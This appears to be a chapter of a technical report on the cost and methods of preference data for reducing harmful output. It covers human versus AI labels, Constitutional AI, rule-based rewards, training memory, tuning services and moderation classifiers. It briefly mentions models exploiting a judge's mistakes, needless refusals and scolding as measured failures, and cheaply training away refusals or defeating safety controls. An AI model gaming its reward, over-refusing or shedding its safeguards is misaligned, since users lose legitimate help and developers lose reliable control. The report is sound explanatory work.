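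*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from Tencent, reports a price of 6.3 yuan for a pair labelled by three annotators, or about $0.29 per label. Its figures are not quite consistent, since 36 pairs at that price would cost 227 yuan and it reports about 150. AI labels have meanwhile become much cheaper. For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0011 per preference label from OpenAI's GPT-4o in February 2025. That is about a fiftieth of the GPT-4 estimate, although the task was different.

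The table applies each price to 50,000 comparisons:

| Source and date of the price | What one price buys | Price | 50,000 pairs, one label each | 50,000 pairs, three labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Human label at list price | $0.67 | $33,500 | $100,500 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Human label | about $0.29 | about $15,000 | about $44,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Human label with software help | $0.10–0.70 | $5,000–35,000 | $15,000–105,000 |
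| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 estimate | Red-teaming conversation, labour only | $1.30 | $65,000 | $195,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 label, both orders | $0.06 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o label | $0.0011 | $55 | $165 |

Three labels per conversation would cost less than $195,000 at the red-teaming price, because a worker writes each conversation only once and the extra judges only read it. Time can be as much of a constraint as money. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' team, 50,000 labels would take four to six months.

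A cheap comparison may also teach the model nothing about harm. If only one pair in 200 contains both a harmful and a harmless answer, as in the earlier calculation for InstructGPT's prompts, a developer who pays $0.67 a pair spends $134 for each comparison that bears on harm. Paying people twice as much to write prompts that provoke harmful answers can therefore be cheaper.

### The $8 million estimate for Llama 2

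Nathan Lambert, an outside researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Llama 2's preference data cost Meta about $8 million. In July 2023, he first put the cost at $20 million to $25 million in *llama 2 from meta*, assuming that Meta paid roughly the market rate. He then noticed that he had confused prompts with conversation turns, of which there were about four per prompt. *Llama 2 follow-up* gives the corrected figure, along with his estimate of $20 million to $45 million for the whole project.

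Neither post gives a price per comparison. According to Personal Learnings, an online copy of the newsletter, Meta bought more than a million comparisons, which puts the estimate at somewhat under $8 each. That price is plausible for multi-turn conversations and paid vendors, but it is several times any price in the table. The estimate gives a rough idea of what a large company might spend, but it is a poor guide to the price of a single label.

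### The people who read the text

The Sama contract was for a toxicity detector, not for preference comparisons, but it required similar reading. The workers labelled detailed descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. The four workers TIME interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, and that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. Some workers said the sessions were rare and unhelpful.

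OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, and later stopped all work with sensitive content.

Later complaints concern people who judge or provoke chatbots directly. In January 2025, six contractors sued Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, saying that work with disturbing prompts had harmed them psychologically. Scale told TechCrunch that it warned contractors about sensitive material, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. Some raters in the Guardian's 2025 report said violent and sexual material had appeared in their tasks without warning, and their time limits had tightened.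 Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many signals and do not directly affect its models.

These accounts come from small numbers of workers, so they cannot show how common such harm is. Ganguli and colleagues report that, judging by informal feedback, Anthropic's crowdworkers enjoyed red teaming and liked the idea of making AI less harmful, although anyone who found it upsetting could have stopped early. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) argues that red teaming carries its own risk because workers have to play someone malicious. It compares red teaming with acting and conflict photography, where people have developed ways to step out of a role or limit their exposure.

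Protecting workers can also leave a developer with less data about the worst material, as happened with Sparrow's rules on stereotypes and insults.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) showed how a developer could train a model to be harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. People still chose the standard, by writing a short list of principles such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response. The method has two stages, with self-correction in steps 1 to 3 and preference training in steps 4 to 6:

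1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harm. Anthropic used about 183,000 of these. People had written about 42,000 of them, and a model generated the rest.
2. The model receives one of the principles, criticises its own answer and rewrites it. It does this up to four times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
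4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
5. A feedback model reads the prompt, a principle and both answers, and gives each answer a probability of being the better one.
6. The developer trains a reward model on these judgements and on about 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, then uses it for reinforcement learning.

The probabilities in step 5 contain more information than a plain choice. If the feedback model gives the first answer a probability of $p$, and $g$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the reward model's loss is

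$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(g) + (1-p) \log \sigma(-g)\,\big]$$

With $p = 0.8$, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of about 1.39. It rises to 0.65 at a gap of 3, so training discourages the reward model from being more confident than its judge.

Anthropic's crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. The evaluation favoured this behaviour because Anthropic had instructed the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who labelled the comparison model's training data had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new model scolded users or added stock phrases telling them they were valued.

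The experiment does not show that AI labels are better than human ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the final model also benefited from self-correction, and that its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. The method also still exposes some people to harmful material, because Anthropic relied on tens of thousands of prompts from human red teamers.

### AI and human labels for the same pairs

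Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly. They took pairs of replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which already had human labels, and had the largest PaLM 2 model label them again. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one small PaLM 2 model with a reward model based on the human labels and another with a reward model based on the AI labels. Human raters judged the replies one at a time:

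| Training | Replies rated harmless | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 64% | 64% |
| Human labels | 76% | 78% |
| AI labels | 88% | 91% |

AI labels and human labels worked about equally well for training models on summaries and helpful dialogue. For summaries, raters preferred the model trained with AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained with human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%.

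The large advantage of AI labels on harmlessness may come partly from weaknesses in the human data, since Anthropic's crowdworkers had no shared definition of harm. An AI judge that applies the same instructions to every pair gives the reward model a more consistent signal. The reward model trained on AI labels matched people's choices slightly less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%), but it produced the more harmless model. So agreement with individual human labels is an imperfect test of an AI judge.

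The researchers did not report how often their models refused harmless requests, so over-refusal may account for some of the gain.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI used AI judges to control how a model refuses as well as whether it does. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with human labels. When the instructions about self-harm were not specific enough, some annotators preferred answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The old labels also went out of date whenever OpenAI changed its policy.

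In their method, people write the policy as a set of simple statements about an answer, such as "it declines the request" or "it judges the user". They also set out which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. A language model then reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. With $p_i$ for the probability of statement $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, the total reward is

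$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

Consider again the customer who wants to make a neighbour's dog ill. Suppose the weights are −8 for giving harmful instructions, +1 for declining and −2 for insulting the user, and the judge is certain about every statement:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
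|---|---|---|---|
| Gives working instructions | 3 | −8 | −5 |
| Declines and suggests ways to deal with the barking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Declines in one sentence | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Declines and insults the customer | −3 | −1 | −4 |

OpenAI did not choose the weights by hand. It generated example answers of each quality and fitted the weights to lower the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

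averaged over pairs of answers. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, as it does for every pair in the table. With a weight of −5 for harmful instructions, their total would be −2, above the insulting refusal, and the loss for that pair would be 3. People's labels served mainly as a check, because the researchers used about 500 hand-labelled answers to improve the judge's instructions.

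In OpenAI's tests, the model trained with rules scored about 97% each on avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals. A model trained on human safety labels avoided practically all unsafe answers but only about 85% of needless refusals. The F1 scores combining the two measures were 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human labels, although better instructions for the annotators might have closed some of the gap. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used the rule-based method since GPT-4.

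The approach suits standards that people can break into simple statements. It is less suitable for judging whether an essay is subtly contemptuous. If the judge consistently misreads a statement, training will teach the model to exploit that mistake.

### Where AI judges are weak

An AI judge can favour answers that look good even when they are wrong. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT label answers to a wide range of prompts and then trained a model on its labels. People preferred the new model's answers more often, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, because more of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT had favoured detailed, well-presented answers. Its labels matched people's 78% of the time on open questions but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions.

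Giving the judge the correct answers raised its accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. For harm, the researchers also changed the pairs. They gave their model 14,000 harmful prompts, used GPT-4 to find about 1,000 that produced harmful answers, and had the model rewrite those answers to be harmless. With all the changes, satisfaction rose by 2.08 points instead of falling.

Liu and colleagues measured how often different judges agreed with their carefully checked labels:

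| Judge | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with the most relevant examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is somewhat circular because the annotators who made the checked labels could use AI tools. More than 70% of the whole dataset also concerns information or coding. But the drop for language models alone on subjective questions is a warning for work on toxicity, where judges often disagree about tone and offence. An AI judge may also share a toxicity classifier's blind spots, and because it judges every pair, no other judge's disagreement would expose them.

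### Human and synthetic data on a fixed budget

Because human and AI labels differ in price, Banerjee and colleagues compared what a developer gets from each for the same money, rather than from the same number of labels. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then with DPO. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000 for each kind of data, plus a $13,000 budget for human data.

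For the synthetic data, a small model wrote conversations and two final replies to each. A larger model then judged each pair 32 times, and the majority decided. This cost $0.0102 for a pair about helpfulness and $0.0194 for a pair of summaries. Judging accounted for almost all of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, and writing cost less than $16. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, so a developer could probably save most of that money by using fewer votes. Lee and colleagues even found that averaging 16 lines of reasoning reduced their judge's agreement with people.

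The budgets bought very different amounts of data for the helpfulness task:

| Budget | Human pairs at $1.30 | Synthetic pairs at $0.0102 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Another model judged how often each trained model's answer was better than a reference answer. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, more data made little difference or made the models worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

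Up to $1,000, no human dataset did better than synthetic data at the same price. At $13,000, the best human dataset, Nvidia's HelpSteer3, beat the highest synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Training Qwen on 230 human pairs cut its win rate from 41% to 20%. With 10,000 pairs the rate reached 52%, still below what synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars.

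The source of the human data mattered as much as the amount. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes performed worse than they had before that training. Reddit users can upvote a comment because it is funny or was posted early, and forum posts are a poor model for an assistant's replies.

The result also depends on the assumed price of each human pair. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. But at $0.10, Liu and colleagues' lowest cost, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. Human data would then produce more helpful outputs at equal cost for two of the three models, although synthetic data would still be the cheaper way to get most of the improvement. The final judge was also a language model, and it may favour some of the same outputs as the model that labelled the synthetic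 data. It agreed with two of the authors about as often as they agreed with each other, but this was measured on only 50 comparisons per task.

None of these experiments measured harmful output, so their relevance to toxicity is an inference. AI labels are probably good value for reducing toxicity too, given the harmlessness results of Lee and colleagues. The early plateau may be more of a problem. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data sets the limit, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it. A generator that has already learned to refuse would produce few harmful replies to compare, so spending more would add more pairs of similar refusals.

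### Combining people and AI judges

Pooling human and AI labels has not worked well. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data in several proportions, and on average no mixture clearly beat spending it all on the better source. Human pairs cost about 130 times as much as synthetic ones, so even when 90% of the budget went to human data, there were 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones for summaries.

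Better evidence supports using human labels to guide the AI judge. Liu and colleagues had people carefully label a small set, then showed the language models the most similar human-labelled examples before each new judgement. This method produced the 93% and 84% agreement rates in their table. They also trained a reward model on the silver labels, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong and sent similar pairs for labelling next.

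They suggest that a developer following this plan could spend $25,000 of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each. But the AI labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000, and three million checks would cost another $30,000. Halving the number of AI labels would leave enough for about 1.25 million checks. A developer concerned with harm would probably need far fewer pairs, and could spend more of the money on people who write difficult prompts, settle borderline cases and check the AI judge's judgements.

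## Why the method needs access to a model's weights

Preference comparisons affect a model only when someone uses them to change its weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this themselves. A developer who uses a model through an API depends on the provider to run the training, and in 2026 OpenAI began withdrawing that service.

### What a text API leaves out

To calculate the DPO loss for the two notes to the flatmate, a developer needs the probability of each note exactly as written. They feed the prompt and the note into the model, read off the probability of each token in the note, and add up the logarithms. An ordinary text API returns only what the model writes. The civil note had a log-probability of −30 in the earlier example, so a developer who could only request notes would see that exact wording about once in 10 trillion attempts. Some APIs also return probabilities for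 the tokens the model writes, but usually not for an answer that the developer supplies.

PPO avoids this problem because the model learns from answers it writes itself. But both methods normally need the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training software calculates the gradient by working backwards through the model's layers, and a text API does not return it. Zeroth-order methods instead change the weights at random and check whether the loss falls, but this still requires the ability to change the weights.

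The developer must also be able to save the new weights and use them for later answers. Customers of a text API normally share one set of weights that they cannot change.

A provider can do all of this for a customer. The customer uploads comparisons, the provider trains a private version of the model, and the customer uses it through the API without having access to the weights.

### Memory for PPO and DPO

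A model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, which uses two bytes per weight. Training it needs about eight times as much memory in a common setup with Adam, a widely used optimizer:

| What the computer stores | Bytes per weight | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| More precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
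| Running average of past gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Adam uses the two averages to decide how far to move each weight. Training keeps the precise copy because many updates are too small to change a weight stored at 16-bit precision.

PPO trains two models, the language model and the value function, and also runs a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model. DPO trains only the language model and needs only the reference model beside it. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

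| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 × 128 GB | 2 × 16 GB | 288 GB |
| DPO | 128 GB | 16 GB | 144 GB |

Both totals leave out the memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length and number of texts the computer processes at once. An Nvidia H100, a processor that many AI companies use for training, typically has 80 GB of memory, so even DPO needs at least two of them.

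Developers can reduce the memory needed for training. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value function with 6 billion parameters each, even when training their 175-billion-parameter model. With DPO, a developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, save them and remove that model from memory.

Training larger models requires many processors. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the gradient from a single comparison takes more than 100 GB of memory for a model with over 30 billion parameters, not counting Adam's averages. Training software therefore splits the gradient and the averages across processors.

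### Low-rank adapters

Most of the memory goes on updating weights, so developers can save a great deal by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The best-known version is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W$, the adapter learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses

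$$W' = W + BA$$

(Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) For a 3 × 3 matrix, the smallest possible adapter has one column and one row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Six numbers determine all nine changes. The reduction is much larger for the matrices in real models. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, needs 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

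Adding rank-16 adapters to all the main matrices of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gives about 42 million trainable numbers, which take up 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each. With 16 GB for the frozen weights, DPO needs about 17 GB plus the intermediate results, compared with 144 GB for full training. It also doesn't need a second copy of the model as the reference, because the developer can recover the original by switching the adapter off.

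The restriction can also limit what the model learns. Google Cloud says full fine-tuning suits highly complex tasks and may produce better quality, but is more expensive to train and run. The choice of rank involves a similar trade-off. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*, a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

Adapters also suit providers with many customers, because one copy of the base model can serve all of them, with a separate adapter for each. The Llama adapter above would take about 84 MB at 16-bit precision.

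### Computing time and price

Even in 2022, preference training took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. OpenAI had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3, so the two later stages added less than 2%.

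Fine-tuning a small open model takes far less compute. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, each with a 200-token prompt and two 150-token answers. The model processes the prompt once with each answer, which makes 700 tokens per comparison and 7 million in all. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, and running the reference model adds two. One pass of DPO through the data with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 0.005 petaflop/s-days. An H100 can realistically sustain 400 trillion operations per second, so it would finish in roughly 20 minutes.

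Google's prices give a similar picture. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gave these prices per million training tokens in August 2026:

| Model | Type of tuning | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | $0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Supervised or preference | $1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Supervised or preference | $5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Supervised or reinforcement learning | $10 |

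Google also counts the prompt twice when billing for preference tuning. One pass through the 10,000 comparisons would cost $35 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $10.50 with Flash Lite. Human labels for the same comparisons would cost $6,700 at $0.67 each, the list price Lee and colleagues used. Raghavendra and colleagues describe annotation as a substantial cost compared with the computing needed for efficient fine-tuning.

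Running the tuned model can cost more than training it. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for a tuned version. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $9 per million output tokens, so a tuned version costs $13.50. For a chatbot that generates 10 million tokens a month, tuning would add $45 to the monthly bill, before any extra charge for input tokens.

### Degrees of access

What a developer can do with a set of comparisons depends on the access they have:

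| Access | Use of comparisons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Any training method | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B |
| Preference tuning by the provider | The provider's method, with a few settings | Gemini 2.5 Flash; GPT-4.1 for some existing customers |
| Reinforcement learning by the provider | Indirect, through a scoring function | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Supervised tuning by the provider | Preferred answers only | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
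| Text only | None in training | Models on OpenAI's API, for new customers |

People with access to a model's weights can use methods that no tuning service in the table offers. For example, REPO trains on a model's internal vectors, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's repair method switches off chosen neurons.

Customers of a preference-tuning service can still remove pairs with very similar answers before uploading their data. Removing these pairs was the most effective remedy for likelihood displacement in experiments by Razin and colleagues. Detecting displacement is harder. Google's service automatically reports the preference loss on the training data and on any validation set the customer supplies, but that loss can fall while the preferred answers become less likely. Customers can, however, save intermediate versions of the model and test them separately.

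With reinforcement learning, a customer supplies a way to score answers instead of a set of comparisons. Google Cloud offers this in preview, and the customer either writes scoring code or has a model do the scoring. An AI judge could check each answer for insults or needless refusals, much like OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

Supervised tuning alone may be enough for a small project. Raghavendra and colleagues divided fixed numbers of training examples between example answers and comparisons, in more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Example answers alone worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 examples in total, but above that, a larger share of comparisons gave better results. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples with three-quarters comparisons did about as well as 20,000 with one-quarter comparisons. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness,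 following instructions and school mathematics, so the threshold could be different for toxicity, where the rejected answer shows the model what to avoid.

### Preference tuning at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's preference-tuning service uses DPO and works with the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out how the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform:

- Since 7 May 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start.
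- Since 2 July, organizations have also needed to have used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training.

A tuned model stops working when OpenAI shuts down the model it is based on. GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will follow on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's guide to DPO. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it.

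OpenAI tests every tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, threats, sexual content and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide doesn't describe any screening of the training data. Testing the finished model is more useful than screening, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. Screening could also reject comparisons meant to reduce insults, since these usually have to contain some insults. But the tests limit how far a customer can relax OpenAI's standards. For example, a company that wanted a model to write explicit romance scenes might fail the sexual content test.

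Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models. Its blog post *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced DPO for the GPT-4.1 family, but in June 2026 Microsoft listed those models for retirement on 14 October. It has kept some older models trainable for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) offered existing customers continued training on those two models, both from 2024.

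### Preference tuning at Google

Google's service accepts up to 10 million text comparisons, and Google recommends at least 100 to 500, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. The customer chooses the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and $\beta$, which controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior. Google recommends a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5 and warns that the model learns nothing at 0. This is because the DPO loss at $\beta = 0$ is 0.69 whatever the weights are.

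Google and OpenAI both recommend supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before preference tuning. A developer who wants less toxicity should check those answers first, because toxic examples among them probably explain why Li and colleagues' models tended to become slightly more toxic during supervised fine-tuning. Google's two guides to preference tuning describe no safety test like OpenAI's, so Google's customers should run their own.

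It is less clear which models a new customer can tune. The August price list offers preference tuning only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, but Google's sample code for starting a job names Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both 2.5 models are also close to retirement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, on Google's forum, a customer reported finding one Google page with a retirement date of 20 October 2026 and another with no date. For newer models, Google has started with supervised tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 20 November announce it for Gemini 3.8 Flash and do not mention preference tuning. A developer should confirm that preference tuning is available for a model before paying for comparisons.

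### The dispute over access

Providers have safety and commercial reasons to keep control of their weights. When OpenAI launched its first API in June 2020, it said it had not released the models instead because selling access would help pay for research, the models were too large for most organizations to run, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off access. A company cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals at little cost.

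These strong reasons for keeping weights private do not fully explain why OpenAI is closing a service in which it held the weights and could block any model that failed its tests. *Deprecations* gives dates for the closure but no reason. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, argues that the most advanced models reduce the need for fine-tuning, although OpenAI had recommended it to businesses only a year earlier. Tessl's argument is plausible for ordinary toxicity, because current models rarely produce harmful answers in their developers' tests and follow instructions about tone well. It is weaker for a company whose unusual standards are hard to put into an instruction.

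Some developers say tuning still makes a large difference. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, one reports that fine-tuning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 91% to 99% on their company's own tests of reading and summarizing documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer and more expensive model, scored 91% without tuning. These figures come from a customer arguing against a shutdown, and they measure accuracy, not harmful output. Other developers object to losing what they have paid for. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asks whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini will be wasted.

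Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts will miss problems they could find by examining or fine-tuning the model. Studies of preference training support this. For instance, researchers found that DPO leaves GPT-2's toxic neurons almost unchanged by comparing the weights before and after training. Casper and colleagues think companies could allow such work without publishing their weights, by giving auditors a special API or letting them work on the company's premises under legal agreements.

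Privacy is another argument for open weights. Jiang and colleagues warn that preference data can reveal annotators' political or ethical views, and customers of a tuning service have to upload that data. Some companies also have to keep their data in one country. The developer of a family wellness app explains in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that its data must stay in Canada. Google began running Gemini 3.8 Flash there in November 2026, but it offers tuning for that model only in the United States and the European Union. With an open model, the developer could keep both the training and the data in Canada, and no provider could shut the model down. However, the developer would have to do the safety testing.

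## External safeguards for developers who use a model through an API

Developers who can only send text to a model and read its answers cannot train it on preference comparisons, but they can control which messages reach the model and which answers reach the user. Most tools for this are classifiers, and how well they work in a product depends on both their accuracy and how rare harmful messages are.

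### One message through a product

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a model that it reaches through an API. A customer writes, "My brother owes me £400. Write him a message that will scare him into paying." With invented scores, the product might handle the message like this:

1. A classifier reads the message and gives it a threat score of 0.35. The bank's limit is 0.6, so the message goes through.
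2. The bank's software adds standing instructions, such as "be polite" and "discuss only banking and payments", and sends everything to the model.
3. The model answers, "Pay me by Friday or you'll be sorry you ever borrowed it."
4. A classifier reads the answer and gives it a threat score of 0.82.
5. Because this is over the limit, the software holds the answer back. It can show a fixed message instead, ask the model for a version without the threat, or send the case to an employee.

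Checking the message is cheaper because the bank doesn't pay for answers to messages it blocks. But the request is ambiguous, since a firm, lawful reminder might also scare the brother, so the classifier has to predict what the model will write. Checking the answer uses the actual text, but the bank has already paid for it.

The standing instructions are very easy to change, but they are the least dependable part. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that developers can request a behavior in a prompt but cannot guarantee it, and that small changes in phrasing or order can produce quite different answers. Instructions can also become less effective as a conversation goes on. In one of their examples, a model instructed to act as a tutor starts at the right level, then drifts toward explanations that are too advanced.

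The provider may run its own checks, as Anthropic does with the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1. The bank can add restrictions to the provider's, but it cannot recover an answer that the provider has blocked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers separately how model developers, companies that build products, users and people who fine-tune models could defeat such controls. Fine-tuning can remove a model's internal safeguards but leave the platform's external controls in place. Ansari also finds that current controls hold up only if the company running the product cooperates.

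### Moderation endpoints

A developer using a moderation endpoint sends text to a classifier on another company's computers and receives scores. OpenAI's free endpoint gives a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. The categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Their definitions can be narrower than their names suggest. The hate category covers only protected groups, so hateful remarks about chess players count as harassment. No category covers financial advice or remarks about competitors, so a bank's assistant could give an investment tip without raising any score.

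Only six of the categories cover images. If a developer sends an image without text, the other seven always return 0, so a hate score of 0 means the endpoint did not check the image for hate.

Developers can also request the scores together with a model's answer. The model still generates the answer as usual, and the API returns it with scores for both the prompt and the answer. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block automatically, since a refusal that discusses a harmful subject can be flagged. Developers also need a plan for failed checks, which return an error instead of scores, because software that treats a missing flag as "safe" would let everything through during an outage.

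Accuracy differs a good deal between categories. It has two parts: precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. A lower limit usually raises recall and reduces precision. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) summarizes the trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier:

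| Category | Area under the curve, text only |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

The threat to the brother belongs to the category with the lowest figure of the 13. Some of the differences between categories may come from the test data, because this measure tends to be lower for categories with few examples. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024.

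OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate their thresholds. A company can also withdraw an endpoint, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective.

### Guard models and small classifiers

A guard model is a language model trained for moderation. Many are free to download, so a developer can run one locally even if their main model is available only through an API. Meta's Llama Guard takes a written policy and a conversation as input, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the category of any violation. Google's ShieldGemma outputs only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether content violates a policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others prohibit.

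The policy is part of the input, so a developer can edit it in minutes. But the guard was trained on particular rules, so it may not apply the new version well. Ronchetti (2026) writes in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* that changing the policy requires new training data and more fine-tuning. That is probably too strict for a small change of definition, but a developer should test any edited policy on labelled examples before relying on it.

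*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with only 0.3 billion parameters that saves time by not writing its verdict token by token. Its input lists the tasks and their possible labels, followed by the text to check. The network processes the whole input at once and produces a vector for each label that depends on both the label and the text. A small second network turns each vector into a score $s$. A text can contain several kinds of harm, so each of the 14 harm labels gets its own probability, $\sigma(s)$. "Safe" and "unsafe" exclude each other, so the probability of "unsafe" is $\sigma(s_{\text{unsafe}} - s_{\text{safe}})$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

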